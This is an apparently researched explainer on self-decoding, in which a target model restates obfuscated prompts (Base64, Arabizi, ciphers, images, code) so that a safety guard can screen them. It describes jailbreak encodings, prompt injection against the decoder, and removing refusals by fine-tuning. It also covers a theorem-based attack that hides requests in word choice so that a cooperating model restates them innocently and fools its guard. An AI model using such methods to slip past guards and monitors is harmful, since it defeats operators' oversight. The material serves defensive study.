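# Risks of asking a vulnerable model to decode inputs for its own guard

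## Why a guard might rely on the model it protects

Companies that offer a chatbot to the public usually train the language model that answers users (the target model) to refuse harmful requests, and add a separate filter (the guard) to catch what the training misses. The guard is usually a smaller language model that only labels text as safe or unsafe. In the common layout, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) describes it, one guard checks the user's prompt before it reaches the target model, and another checks the response before it reaches the user.

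In *SoK*, a survey of guards, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) count an attack as successful only when the guard lets the exchange through and the target model still produces harmful content. The attack success rate is the share of harmful attempts that meet both conditions. The false positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the guard blocks, also matters because a guard that blocked everything would have an attack success rate of zero but be useless.

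Guards run on every message, so they are kept small to limit delay and computing costs. *Safety Context Injection* (2026), for instance, uses a dedicated lightweight model to assess each query once before the protected model receives it. Because guards are small, they cannot read everything the protected model can.

Base64 gives a harmless illustration. It is a standard way of writing computer data in printable characters, and e-mail programs have long used it for attachments. The method takes three characters at a time, treats them as a string of 24 bits, cuts the string into four pieces of six bits, and writes each piece as one of 64 symbols. "How" turns into "SG93", and the question "How do I boil an egg?" turns into this:

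`SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/`

The encoding has no secret key, so anyone with the table can reverse it. But a filter that looks for suspicious words finds no words in the encoded string, and a guard that learned from ordinary English may do little better. According to *DecipherGuard* (2025), Llama Guard, a widely used open guard model, was trained on English data, and Base64, simple letter-shift ciphers and languages such as Zulu can all get past it. A capable target model, however, reads the string and explains how to boil the egg.

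Base64 is one way to obfuscate a request, or hide its meaning. Others include rare languages, computer code and pictures of text. Obfuscated input can also get past the target model's own safety training, which may never have covered text in that form even though the model understands it. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), lists encodings like Base64 among the techniques for a jailbreak, an input that gets a model to do what it was trained to refuse. *Blind, Not Weak* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls the guard's half of the problem the "decode gap". Some of this gap may be permanent, because researchers have proved that a filter that uses less compute than its model can be unable to tell certain harmful inputs from harmless ones.

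Checking only the response does not solve this problem, because an attacker can ask for the answer in the same cipher. In *AttackEval*, Wang (2026) finds drawbacks to the two obvious alternatives. Treating all heavily encoded text as suspicious also flags programmers who paste in Base64 strings. Decoding the input before the guard inspects it takes computation and introduces errors.

### Borrowing the target model as a decoder

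The decoder, which turns obfuscated input into plain text for the guard, need not be a language model. *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026), a study of AI agents, recommends removing layers of encoding one by one and scanning the restored text before the agent accepts a task. An ordinary program can decode Base64 exactly and with little computation, and instructions in the input can't stop it from doing so. But a program only works if someone has anticipated the format. Arabizi, which is Arabic typed in Latin letters and digits, has no single standard spelling for a program to reverse, and a lookup table can't identify the request in a riddle or a flowchart.

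So the decoder often has to be a model, and there is a decent argument for using the target model itself. An obfuscated request can only do its intended harm if the target model can work out what it means, so the guard needs to decode the inputs that the target can read. A smaller decoder would miss some of them, which is the problem decoding was supposed to solve. Here, self-decoding means a design in which the target model, or a copy of it, does the decoding. It works as follows.

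1. The user's input arrives, and the system holds it back for the moment.
2. The system gives the input to the target model with a fixed instruction to restate it in plain language and not to answer it.
3. The guard receives the restatement and labels it safe or unsafe.
4. If the label is unsafe, the user gets a refusal. If it is safe, the target model receives the original input and answers it.

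Zhang and colleagues built this pipeline for models that handle images and text. The target model first transcribes whatever is in the image, then restates the request in a sentence or two, and an off-the-shelf guard judges the result.

The guard judges the plain-text statement, while the target model acts on the original input. In the egg example, the guard reads "The user asks how to boil an egg", and the target model then answers `SG93IGRvIEkgYm9pbCBhbiBlZ2c/`. Nothing in the pipeline checks that the two agree. The guard's verdict is useful only if the decoding is faithful, meaning that the plain text states what the target model would act on, with nothing added, dropped or softened.

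One variant removes this mismatch. In *Recoverable but Unused*, Bin Safi (2026) had models decode a request and then answer their own decoding, without the original input or a separate guard. The only check is the model's own tendency to refuse harmful requests once they are decoded. The experiment tested five open models on 50 harmful requests in each of three rewritten forms: Arabic in Arabizi, Hindi in a fixed Latin-letter scheme called ITRANS, and English in Leetspeak, which swaps letters for digits. Refusals rose in eleven of the fifteen combinations of model and form. In the best case, Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, went from refusing 34% of the ITRANS requests to 86%, compared with 100% when the same requests were in Hindi script.

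This is possible because models can recover far more of a request's meaning than they use when responding. Qwen3-4B, another small model, picked the right meaning for 78.5% of harmful Arabizi requests in a multiple-choice test, but refused only 5% of such requests when it had to respond to them directly. It refused 94% when they were written in Arabic script. Asking the model for the meaning first lets the guard use this ability.

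In Bin Safi's wider test of ten models, when rewriting a request stopped a model from refusing, the model usually rambled off topic instead. No model gave specific harmful content in more than 4.5% of its responses to any type of rewriting. Models this small often lose track of what a rewritten request means. The largest one, with 27 billion parameters, had the highest rate of specific harm on Arabizi (4%), and Bin Safi suggests that bigger models, which read such text more fluently, may behave differently. A decoder seems most useful for those bigger models, which the study did not test.

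An answer based on the decoded restatement of an input can't draw on anything the restatement leaves out, such as the exact wording, the layout of a table, or the details of a photograph. To preserve these, a product has to send the original on to the target model.

### How the statement can fail

Decoders make ordinary mistakes. In Bin Safi's experiment, decodings of ITRANS, where a fixed table determines each letter, scored 0.86 to 0.92 for character similarity to the correct text. Decodings of Arabizi scored 0.45 to 0.80, and sometimes a harmful keyword became an innocent Arabic phrase. This did little damage in Bin Safi's design because the model then answered the innocent phrase. The same mistake becomes dangerous when a guard checks the decoded text but the target model receives the original. The guard approves the innocent phrase, and the target model may then decode the original correctly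 and answer the harmful request.

A decoder may also refuse, because its safety training can make it decline even to restate a harmful request. The guard then receives a harmless apology instead of the decoded request. The system should probably block the input whenever the decoder refuses, but the designer has to plan for this and needs a reliable way to recognise a refusal.

Worse, the decoder can follow instructions in the text instead of decoding them. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats text supplied as data as an instruction. A decoding request is an easy target because it puts the attacker's text directly after the system's instruction. If the attacker's text contains instructions, the decoder may carry them out and pass the result to the guard as though it were a translation. A deployed translation product has shown this behaviour. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection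 (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains why the problem is hard to fix. Databases can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so it has no such boundary to enforce. David C calls the result an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted component that an outsider can trick into misusing its privileges.

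Zhang and colleagues saw this risk and instructed the decoder not to solve the request or comply with it. They credit this restriction with keeping the decoder from becoming a second attack surface. If David C is right, a restriction written in words makes an injection less likely but cannot rule one out. Zhang and colleagues tested encoded harmful requests, so their results are little evidence of how the decoder would handle text written to command it.

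Security researchers usually separate jailbreaks from prompt injections by who is attacking whom. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes a jailbreak as the user working against the intent of the model's designer. In a prompt injection, an outsider works against the user's intent, for example by planting instructions in a web page that the user's assistant will read. Self-decoding blurs this distinction because a single message can carry an injection for the decoder and a jailbreak for the target model.

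An attacker may also have tampered with the decoder before the input arrives. NIST describes attackers who use further training to remove a model's refusals, either through a company's public fine-tuning service or on openly available weights. It also describes pre-trained models with hidden triggers that survive later safety training. A decoder altered in either way could restate harmful requests in bland terms. Tampering can also affect only the context, the text from earlier in the conversation. Decoding in a fresh session clears that context but doesn't repair altered weights.

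The remaining failure can occur even when the plain text is a fair reading of the input, because the target model may later act on a different reading. The decoding call tells the model to be brief and not to answer, while the answering call may include the whole conversation, different instructions and access to tools. A two-sentence restatement of a long document will leave something out, possibly the part that shapes the answer. Even for short requests, Qwen3-4B's results on Arabizi show how far a model's reading when asked to decode can differ from its reading in normal use.

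### How much detection depends on the decoder

A little arithmetic shows what is at stake. Let *d* be the chance that the decoding of a harmful request is faithful. Let *g* be the guard's hit rate when it receives a faithful decoding, and *g₀* its hit rate when it does not. The share of harmful requests that the guard catches is then

*D* = *d* × *g* + (1 − *d*) × *g₀*

Suppose the decoder restates 95% of harmful requests faithfully (*d* = 0.95), and the guard catches 98% of those (*g* = 0.98) and 5% of the rest (*g₀* = 0.05). The guard's overall catch rate, *D*, is then 0.931 + 0.0025, or about 93%. If an attacker finds a style of writing that the decoder restates faithfully only one time in ten, the same guard catches only 0.098 + 0.045, or about 14%, of harmful requests in that style.

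These numbers are illustrative, but the two for the guard are plausible. Zhang and colleagues found that guards blocked 97.4% of harmful requests in plain text, and that text-only guards blocked none when the request came as a picture.

In this example, each ten-point drop in *d* lowers detection by 9.3 points. A better guard barely helps when decoding usually fails: raising *g* from 0.98 to 1.00 in the bad case only moves *D* from 14.3% to 14.5%. Raising *g₀* helps more, but that depends on how the decoder fails. If it produces gibberish or a refusal, the system can detect the failure and block the input, though this will cause some false positives. A decoder that fails this way is far safer than one that fails equally often but produces fluent, innocent sentences, which give the guard no evidence of a harmful input.

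The bigger problem is that the attacker has some control over *d*. Testing a decoder on a fixed list of ciphers measures the average *d* over that list, but an adaptive attacker, who designs attacks with knowledge of the defence, searches for the inputs where *d* is lowest. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks against twelve published defences and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them, although most of the original evaluations had reported rates near zero. There is the same reason to doubt a decoding accuracy of 95% measured on a fixed list. An attacker can also simply keep trying. If *D* is 93% and attempts are independent, an attacker with ten tries would get at least one past the guard about half the time.

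### When both checks fail on the same input

The target model may still refuse an input that gets past the guard. This is the usual argument for having two layers, and it depends on an assumption about how they fail.

Suppose a certain kind of attack beats each of two checks 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, both checks fail on 0.10 × 0.10 = 1% of attempts. If half the inputs that beat one check also beat the other, both fail on 5%. If exactly the same inputs beat both, both fail on 10%, and the second check adds nothing. This overlap is called shared failure when one input defeats both the target model and its checker because they have the same weaknesses.

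NIST warns that systems for detecting harmful text may have failures correlated with those of the models they monitor. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which concerns software that AI models write, defend and test, gives a reason to expect this when one model fills several roles. If the model tends to overlook a flaw in one role, it will tend to overlook it in the others. In self-decoding, the guard may be a quite different model from a different company, but it receives only the target model's restatement of the request. An input that the target model handles badly can therefore both make the restatement unreliable and get a harmful answer.

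Adding more guards would not fix this. Zanolini (2026), in *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors*, tested twelve small AI monitors that had to approve or block company payments. The monitors came from four model families, and each read one of three sources of evidence. Every attack that reliably got a fraudulent payment approved came through one of the sources and fooled only the monitors reading that source. Three monitors reading the same document protected about as well as one. By the same logic, three guards reading the same bad restatement would all approve it.

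One of Zanolini's remedies was to add a rule engine, a plain program that compares the fields of a payment and that persuasive text cannot affect. With it, an approval rule could again stop every fraud among the study's attacks without blocking correct payments. This works for payments because a company keeps independent records of what it owes and to whom. A decoding program can similarly provide an independent reading of a request in Base64. But for a request in an improvised cipher or a rarely written dialect, the model's reading may be the only one available.

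## What a filter cheaper than the model cannot read

A company whose guard fails on Base64 can train it on Base64, and then do the same for Arabizi and Leetspeak, but in the worst case no amount of such training will close the decode gap and remove the need to borrow the target model as a decoder. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proved that if a filter does much less computation than the model behind it, there can be harmful prompts that the filter can't tell from harmless ones, however well it is trained. The proof relies on a cryptographic assumption and a model built specially for the purpose, so applying the result to real guards takes some care.

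### The model, the users and the filter

The theorem concerns three programs. Ball and colleagues define a language model as a program that takes a prompt and the text written so far and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The system draws a token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The model may take up to time *t* per token.

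An innocent prompt generator, *G*, is a weak language model that stands in for honest users by writing harmless prompts. It must have high entropy, meaning it writes a great many different prompts rather than repeating a few.

A prompt filter receives each prompt and either rejects it or passes it on. Its makers can train it on real data and query the model during training, but the filter does not have full access to the model's weights when it runs. It must accept *G*'s prompts with high probability and run faster than the model. A filter as capable as the model could replace it, and its makers would then face the original problem of making a powerful model safe.

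### Puzzles that take a fixed amount of work

The cryptographic ingredient is the time-lock puzzle, which Rivest, Shamir and Wagner introduced in 1996. It is quick to make, and anyone can solve it, but only after a set amount of computation. Their version uses repeated squaring. The puzzle-maker multiplies two primes to get *n*, picks a starting number *r*, and asks for the remainder when *r*^(2^*t*) is divided by *n*. A solver who doesn't know the primes has to square *r*, take the remainder after dividing by *n*, and repeat with each result until they have done this *t* times.

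Take *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, so that the puzzle is 2^(2^10) mod 77. Ten squarings give these remainders:

2 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16 → 25 → 9 → 4 → 16

Someone who knows that 77 = 7 × 11 can find the answer at once. They compute (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. By Euler's theorem, 2^60 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 77, so multiples of 60 can be dropped from the exponent. The exponent 2^10 is 1,024, or 17 × 60 + 4, so the answer is 2^4 = 16.

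Numbers this small offer no protection, because anyone can factor 77 and the remainders start repeating at the fifth squaring. Real puzzles use an *n* with hundreds of digits. If *n* has 2,048 binary digits and the puzzle requires a billion squarings, its maker still needs only a few thousand multiplications to find the answer.

Extra processors don't help the solver much, since each squaring needs the result of the previous one. Marinov and Fitzgerald (2026) point out in *Lecture 18*, their notes on an MIT lecture by Gluch, that a filter could therefore run many checks in parallel and still not solve the puzzle in time. Nobody has proved that a faster method is impossible, but cryptographers believe it is after decades of experience, and the theorem assumes it. A quantum computer could break this version of the puzzle, but newer versions might resist it.

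### Hiding a request in the choice of words

If an attacker pastes a puzzle straight into a prompt and asks the model to solve it, a filter could block the prompt by banning anything that looks like a long random number, as Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) points out. The attack in the proof avoids such a ban by hiding the puzzle in ordinary prose.

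Suppose *G* is equally likely to write "egg" or "potato" next. Normally a random bit decides which. If the sender supplies the bit instead, with 0 for "egg" and 1 for "potato", the prompt carries one hidden bit, and anyone with a copy of *G* can recover it. As long as the supplied bits look random, the prompt looks like any other prompt from *G*.

Uneven probabilities are harder. If "egg" has a probability of three quarters, three of the four pairs of bits lead to "egg", and a reader can't tell which of the three the sender used. The scheme carries this uncertainty into the choice of the next word, so the reader can eventually recover every bit.

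The adversarial prompt generator, *G*′, uses this as follows.

1. It makes a time-lock puzzle and finds the solution by the shortcut.
2. It encrypts a harmful request, using the solution as the key.
3. It packs the puzzle and the encrypted request into a string of random-looking bits.
4. It writes a prompt with *G*, using the string in place of random bits.

A modified model, *M*′, recovers the string from the wording, solves the puzzle by squaring *t* times, and decrypts the result. If it finds a harmful request, it answers that request. Otherwise it responds to the visible prompt exactly as the original model, *M*, would.

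A product of two primes is not a random number, so a filter might detect it. To make the string look random, *G*′ includes only a hash of *n*, a scrambled and slightly shortened version. Several values of *n* can match one hash, so *M*′ has to try each of them.

The theorem is that for every model *M* and every high-entropy generator *G*, there are a *G*′ and an *M*′ with three properties:

- When *G*′ hides a harmful request in a prompt, *M*′ responds almost exactly as *M* would to the same request in plain text.
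- On prompts from *G*, *M*′ almost always behaves just like *M*.
- No filter that runs in much less than *t*^ε steps, where ε is a fixed number between 0 and 1, can tell the prompts of *G*′ from those of *G* with more than a slight advantage.

The second property holds because an innocent prompt "decrypts" to random bits, which very rarely spell out a harmful request. The third holds because a fast filter can't tell the packed string from truly random bits, since doing so would break the puzzle. Prompts written with truly random bits are the innocent prompts of *G*, apart from tiny rounding errors. So a filter that blocks the hidden requests must block innocent prompts about as often.

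### The model as the obvious decoder

Reading every message of this kind takes about as much computing time as the model has. The target model is an obvious candidate for decoding them, since it has that much time by definition and the company already runs it. The theorem doesn't apply to self-decoding, because it covers only filters that are much faster than the model, and a guard that waits for the target model's restatement is part of a filter that takes at least as long as the model. Self-decoding requires an extra call to the large model for every message.

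Ball and colleagues conclude that an AI system's intelligence can't be separated from its judgment. Self-decoding tries to separate them by having the large model read and the small guard judge. The theorem doesn't rule this out, but *M*′ shows how it could fail. *M*′ has enough computing time to read the hidden request, but it isn't built to report what it finds. It looks for the hidden string in the wording of the whole prompt, so if the system puts a decoding instruction in front of the user's text, the string comes out garbled. *M*′ then acts like the ordinary model and restates only the harmless surface text. The guard approves the prompt, and *M*′ receives it again without the instruction, finds the hidden request and answers it.

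Answering the restatement instead of the original, as in Bin Safi's experiment, would stop this particular attack, because a paraphrase changes the words that carry the hidden bits. Ball and colleagues also studied filters that can rewrite prompts, and proved that a hidden request can survive a given class of edits if some watermark (a hidden statistical mark that identifies a model's text) survives the same edits. No known watermark provably survives every rewording, so unrestricted paraphrasing may still work as a defense.

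### When the model cooperates with the attacker

The result is much stronger if the attacker and the model share a secret key, which the time-lock version doesn't require. *G*′ can encrypt the request with the key and hide it in the wording as before, and *M*′ can decrypt it without solving a puzzle. Ball and colleagues proved that no polynomial-time filter can then detect the hidden requests, which covers essentially every practical filter, including filters far more powerful than the model. The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. This is a weaker assumption than the existence of time-lock puzzles. For a single message with a key of the same length, the proof needs no cryptographic assumption.

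In a second variant, everyone knows the model's public key, including the filter. The attacker encrypts with it, and only the model has the private key to decrypt. This also defeats every polynomial-time filter.

How far a guard can trust its decoder depends heavily on which of these variants is used. With a time-lock puzzle, a suspicious company could give the prompt to a different model with as much computing time and compare the two readings. With a shared key, it can't make that comparison, because a second model without the key can't read the message, however powerful it is. The only decoder is the model cooperating with the attacker. The chance of a faithful decoding, *d* in the earlier formula, then depends on what that model tends to report, not on how hard the cipher is.

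*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), a revised version of the work, says that such cooperation "may be uncommon". But a model doesn't have to be scheming to cooperate, since an attacker who can fine-tune it can teach it a private cipher.

### How far the proof reaches

Marinov and Fitzgerald explain that, for each honest model, the theorem supplies a new, malicious model built around it. They add that this is no evidence that any particular deployed model can be jailbroken. As far as anyone knows, no company's chatbot has a routine for extracting time-lock puzzles from the wording of its prompts. Quanta Magazine is less careful and presents the theorem as showing that any filter-based protection, now or in the future, can be bypassed.

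The theorem also does not depend on how common such prompts are. A guard could stop 99.9% of the attacks that people actually try, and the theorem would still be true.

Ball and colleagues have a reasonable reply to the complaint that their model is contrived. An outside body that imposes a filter without seeing a model's internals needs the filter to work for every model, so even one contrived counterexample is enough to show that it doesn't. In their 2025 version, they also cite the 2016 attack on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, in which thieves stole more than $60 million by exploiting a type of flaw that had once seemed artificial. The first argument is strong for a regulator that can't inspect the model, but weaker for a company that trained the model and has some idea of what is in it.

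The theorem also requires a larger gap in computing time than one might expect. If ε were one half and the model took a million steps, the theorem would apply to filters that take far fewer than a thousand. These numbers are only a rough guide, because the real value of ε is unspecified and the theorem is about how times grow. Still, the theorem does not clearly cover a guard with a tenth of the model's computing time. Ball and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the resources invested in safety must at least match those invested in capability. That goes further than the theorem, although the two would be closer under the stronger assumption that repeated squaring has practically no shortcuts.

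The main theorem also doesn't cover guards on the response. *M*′ answers in plain words, so an output guard might still catch the answer. A companion theorem covers output filters, even ones that run longer than the model, but it assumes that the harm in a response is hidden and only emerges later.

The revised version adds an experiment with two real guards and 1,097 jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 (8 billion parameters) let through 34% of the prompts in plain text and between 66% and 88% in each of five simple encodings. Google's ShieldGemma (2 billion parameters) already let through 79% in plain text, and between 78% and 92% in the encodings.

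Simple encodings like these take very little computation to undo, so the guards had plenty of computing power but lacked the skill. That is a different problem from the one Ball and colleagues' theory describes, although they take the result as support for it. Jaiden Fairoze, who led a related study that got ciphered requests past the filters of several commercial chatbots, told Quanta Magazine, "We didn't really use any actual cryptography." Real guards fail long before they reach the theorem's limit. More training could fix some of those failures, but the guard would have to keep up with whatever the target model learns to read.

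### Stronger models read more ciphers

How hard it is for a filter to keep up with a model depends on how quickly decoding improves as models become more capable. Models were still poor at decoding in April 2025. The best model tested in *CipherBank* (2025), which measures decryption of classical and custom ciphers, scored 45.14 on tasks that human codebreakers can solve. *CipherBank* also found a large gap between ordinary chat models and those trained to reason at length.

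*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from Anthropic, measures how much accuracy Claude models lose when harmless biology and other science questions are wrapped in known jailbreaks, compared with the plain versions. Of the 28 jailbreaks tested, 19 used ciphers. Haiku 4.5, the smallest model, lost 33.1% of its accuracy on average. Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost only 7.7% when it had the maximum allowance for extended thinking, which lets a model work through a problem before answering.

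Decoding seems to explain much of the difference. Zhu and colleagues checked the transcripts of three models on one set of graduate-level science questions and found that successful decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (*r* = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could decode four complex ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, and most of Haiku's failures came in decoding, before it could start on the science. Extended thinking also reduced the losses substantially, although this was measured by accuracy on the questions, not by checking the decoding. All the models belong to one family, so the size of the effect may differ in others.

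If a company puts a guard built on a model like Haiku in front of a target model like Opus, there will be ciphers that only the target can read. Upgrading only the target will probably increase the number of such ciphers. This is a good practical argument for self-decoding, and it doesn't depend on time-lock puzzles.

Using the same model to decode and to answer isn't enough if the decoding call gets less time to think. A system that decodes with a quick call and answers with extended thinking could miss a cipher when decoding, then solve it when answering. That would recreate the gap between filter and model, even though both use the same weights. The decoding call probably needs to be allowed at least as much thinking as the answering call, which increases the compute it uses.

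*Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning* (Huang, Li and Tang, 2024) found that a guard missed much of the harmful content in cipher even when it was built on the same model as its target. That guard had to judge the encoded conversation directly, whereas self-decoding is easier because the model only has to translate. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which models could translate a cipher accurately even though they struggled to reason in it.

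## Decoding before screening: the recover-and-reguard experiments

Even an accurate translation of a cipher is useful only if it improves the guard's decisions. *Blind, Not Weak*, the July 2026 paper by Zhang and colleagues, tested this by adding a self-decoding step before five ordinary guards. Transcribing images helped a great deal. Restating requests in plain language helped against most attacks but not the most damaging one, and it made one guard worse overall. The configuration that stopped the most attacks also refused most of the harmless requests in the test.

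### Who decodes, and what the decoder receives

In the main experiments, the target model does all the decoding, without a copy or separate decoder. The system calls it up to three times per input, to transcribe any image, to restate the request, and to answer the original input if the guard allows it. The restating call receives the transcription joined to the user's text, but not the image. The target models, Qwen2.5-VL (7 billion parameters) and InternVL3 (8 billion), are small open models that accept images and text.

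Zhang and colleagues also tested an optional stage called reguarding, in which the same guard labels both the restatement and the joined text from before decoding. The system blocks the input if either label is unsafe. They added this stage because a two-sentence restatement can omit whatever would have led the guard to flag the input. When the input is only text, reguarding gives the guard the same text it would have received without a decoder.

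### The attacks and the scoring

Zhang and colleagues took 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public benchmark, and encoded each in eleven ways. Five of the encodings are text: set theory, formal logic, classical Chinese, Base64, and CodeAttack, which hides a request inside a programming exercise. The other six are images. Four show the whole request as a list, as a flowchart, in faint letters or behind thin bars. Another moves only the key phrase into the image, and the last, a "distraction grid", scatters parts of the request among harmless questions.

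WildGuard, Llama Guard 3, Qwen3Guard and ThinkGuard read only text, while GuardReasoner-VL also reads images. Zhang and colleagues ran 30 configurations, pairing each guard with each of the two target models in three set-ups: the guard alone, with decoding, and with decoding plus reguarding.

The main safety score is the ensemble attack success rate, which is the share of requests for which at least one of eleven encoded versions gets a harmful answer. With only Llama Guard 3 protecting Qwen, the average attack succeeded 17% of the time, but at least one of the eleven succeeded for 66% of requests. The ensemble rate is a better measure of what an attacker can do, because an attacker can try several encodings.

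The experiments measure usefulness by over-refusal on 300 harmless prompts, each sent once as text and once as an image. Over-refusal includes refusals by the target model as well as blocks by the guard, so it is broader than the guard's false positive rate. With no guard, Qwen refused 25.8% of these prompts and InternVL3 refused 59.8%.

The prompts come from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of harmless requests that look harmful, so ordinary users would see fewer refusals. In a companion paper, *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) measured the difference for plain text. WildGuard blocked 78% of such hard prompts but 13% of ordinary harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 10% and 1%, respectively.

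GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, scored all the responses. Its agreement with human labels was 0.68 for harm and 0.79 for refusals, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This agreement is good enough to compare set-ups, though the absolute rates depend somewhat on the choice of judge.

### Blind guards and weak guards

Guards may miss encoded attacks because the content never reaches them, rather than because they judge it badly. In the cleanest test of this, from a companion paper, Zhang and colleagues sent guards the same 100 plainly worded harmful requests, first as text and then as pictures of that text. WildGuard blocked all 100 as text and none as pictures, while Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 as text and none as pictures. GuardReasoner-VL, which can read images, blocked 99 in both formats.

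On pictures, the two text-only guards blocked no requests, whether harmful, hard but harmless, or ordinary. They have no image input, and the software drops the picture before calling them. Their output was therefore the same whatever the picture contained, whereas a weak guard would still react to some inputs more than others. Better training on harmful text could not have helped.

The obvious remedy for images is a guard that can read them. With no defense, Pixtral-12B, which readily answers these requests, gave harmful answers to 60% of the pictures. GuardReasoner-VL cut this to 2% without decoding.

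The claim is less exact for encoded text, because a text-only guard does receive it. WildGuard blocked 54% of the set-theory requests and 29% of the formal-logic requests before any decoding, so it could extract some information from the encoded text. Zhang and colleagues accept that their account makes no prediction for text encodings for this reason.

To find out which part of the pipeline does the work, they gave WildGuard four versions of the six image attacks, with Qwen as the decoder:

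| What WildGuard received | Attacks blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Only the text that came with the image | 9% | 0% |
| Transcription | 92% | 69% |
| Paraphrase of the transcription | 42% | 46% |
| Decoded transcription | 69% | 48% |

WildGuard caught the most attacks when it screened the transcription, and it missed more when the transcription was decoded first. The paraphrase, which rewords the transcription without decoding it, lost most of the revealing words. It kept 25% of the original request's content words, compared with 40% after decoding and 80% in the transcription.

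Most of these images, though, show the request in plain English. Once the model has transcribed them, it has little left to decode, so this isn't quite a test of deciphering.

Transcription increased the blocking of harmless images much more for some guards than for others, because a guard that blocks too much harmless text does the same with images once it can read them. With transcription, Llama Guard 3's blocking rate rose by 70 points on image attacks and by only 9 on harmless images. WildGuard's rose by 84 points on attacks and 69 on harmless images.

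The text encodings are a better test of self-decoding. With decoding, WildGuard's block rate rose from 54% to 92% for set theory, from 29% to 83% for formal logic, from 20% to 46% for classical Chinese and from 0% to 20% for Base64. For CodeAttack it barely changed, going from 28% to 27%.

These gains came from a rather poor decoder. A separate check compared Qwen's restatements with the original requests and found that only 42% still made the same specific request. For formal logic the figure was 18%, yet WildGuard blocked 83% of the restatements. In terms of the earlier formula, *d* was low but *g₀* was high. Restatements that lost the details often kept enough of the topic for the guard to block them, so an unfaithful restatement is dangerous only when it also looks harmless.

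For Base64, none of the restatements matched the original request. This did little harm, because neither target model could read Base64 when answering, and the attack almost never worked. Results from models this small provide little evidence about ciphers that a frontier model can read.

### What the full pipeline achieved

The table lists the ensemble attack success rate and then the over-refusal rate for Qwen, both as percentages. Lower is better for both. Without any defence, the attack success rate was 89% and the over-refusal rate was 26%.

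| Guard | Guard alone | With decoding | With decoding and reguarding |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 77 / 48 | 68 / 62 | 43 / 83 |
| Qwen3Guard | 75 / 49 | 68 / 62 | 50 / 83 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84 / 65 | 71 / 59 | 63 / 85 |
| ThinkGuard | 79 / 44 | 81 / 47 | 58 / 62 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66 / 29 | 78 / 33 | 49 / 36 |

Decoding alone lowered the attack success rate for three guards, barely changed it for ThinkGuard and raised it by 12 points for Llama Guard 3. None of these changes was statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons, nor were any of the five changes on InternVL3.

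Reguarding lowered the attack success rate for every guard on both target models, and eight of the ten reductions remained statistically significant after the correction. It also raised over-refusal in all ten cases. None of the 30 configurations got the attack success rate down to 40% while keeping over-refusal below 70%.

Llama Guard 3 with both stages is probably the most usable configuration, since its refusal rate on harmless prompts is only about ten percentage points higher than that of Qwen alone. But an attacker with eleven encodings still gets a harmful answer to about half the requests.

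The results for decoding depend heavily on whether CodeAttack is included. When Zhang and colleagues left it out, nine of the ten changes from decoding became significant improvements, but only two of the ten from reguarding did. Decoding is therefore a better defence against attackers who don't use code than it appears from the table. Operators of a public system can't assume that attackers won't use code, because CodeAttack has been public since 2024.

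The pipeline also made 2.2 times as many calls to the target model as a guard alone and took 1.9 times as long. The number of calls less than triples because text inputs skip transcription and blocked inputs never reach the answering stage.

### Removing the decoding step

If most of the benefit for images comes from transcription, the system could skip decoding and give the guard the joined text directly. Zhang and colleagues tried this with all five guards on Qwen. The first two numeric columns show ensemble attack success rates over all eleven attacks, where lower is better. The last two show refusals of harmless requests sent as images.

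| Guard | Attack success, with decoding | Attack success, without | Harmless images refused, with decoding | Harmless images refused, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 68% | 66% | 57% | 76% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68% | 64% | 59% | 72% |
| ThinkGuard | 81% | 68% | 45% | 58% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 78% | 58% | 28% | 33% |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 71% | 82% | 60% | 81% |

Removing decoding helped Llama Guard 3 by 20 points and hurt GuardReasoner-VL by 11. GuardReasoner-VL could already read the images, so transcription added little, and most of its gain from the pipeline came from decoding. With decoding, the success rate of set theory attacks against it fell from 43% to 5%. Transcription helped Llama Guard 3 a lot, but decoding hurt it more on one attack than it helped on the others.

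Some of these differences are more reliable than others. For every guard except WildGuard, the results without decoding came from a separate run, and results drift by about 8 to 10 points between runs even when nothing has changed. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat only Llama Guard 3's 20-point change as unambiguous. They call the changes for ThinkGuard and GuardReasoner-VL directional evidence, and count Qwen3Guard's as no effect.

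Decoding has a more uniform effect on harmless images. All five guards refused more of them without it, probably because a short restatement softens alarming wording. Zhang and colleagues conclude that decoding mainly makes the system more usable, and that researchers have mistaken it for a safety mechanism. That seems fair for images, but it understates the safety benefit for set theory and formal logic, where decoding cut WildGuard's attack success rates from 12% to 1% and from 14% to 4%, respectively.

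A company has to test decoding with its own guard and with the kinds of attacks its target model can read, because it can't assume from one published result that the step will help.

### How decoding can hide an attack

CodeAttack stores the words of a harmful request as data inside a program that the model is told to finish. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, Qwen's restatement describes the program as a function that joins some words into a sentence and then lists the steps of "a main task", but it includes none of the harmful words. The guard approves what looks like a programming question. The target model then receives the original, completes the code, puts the request back together and answers it.

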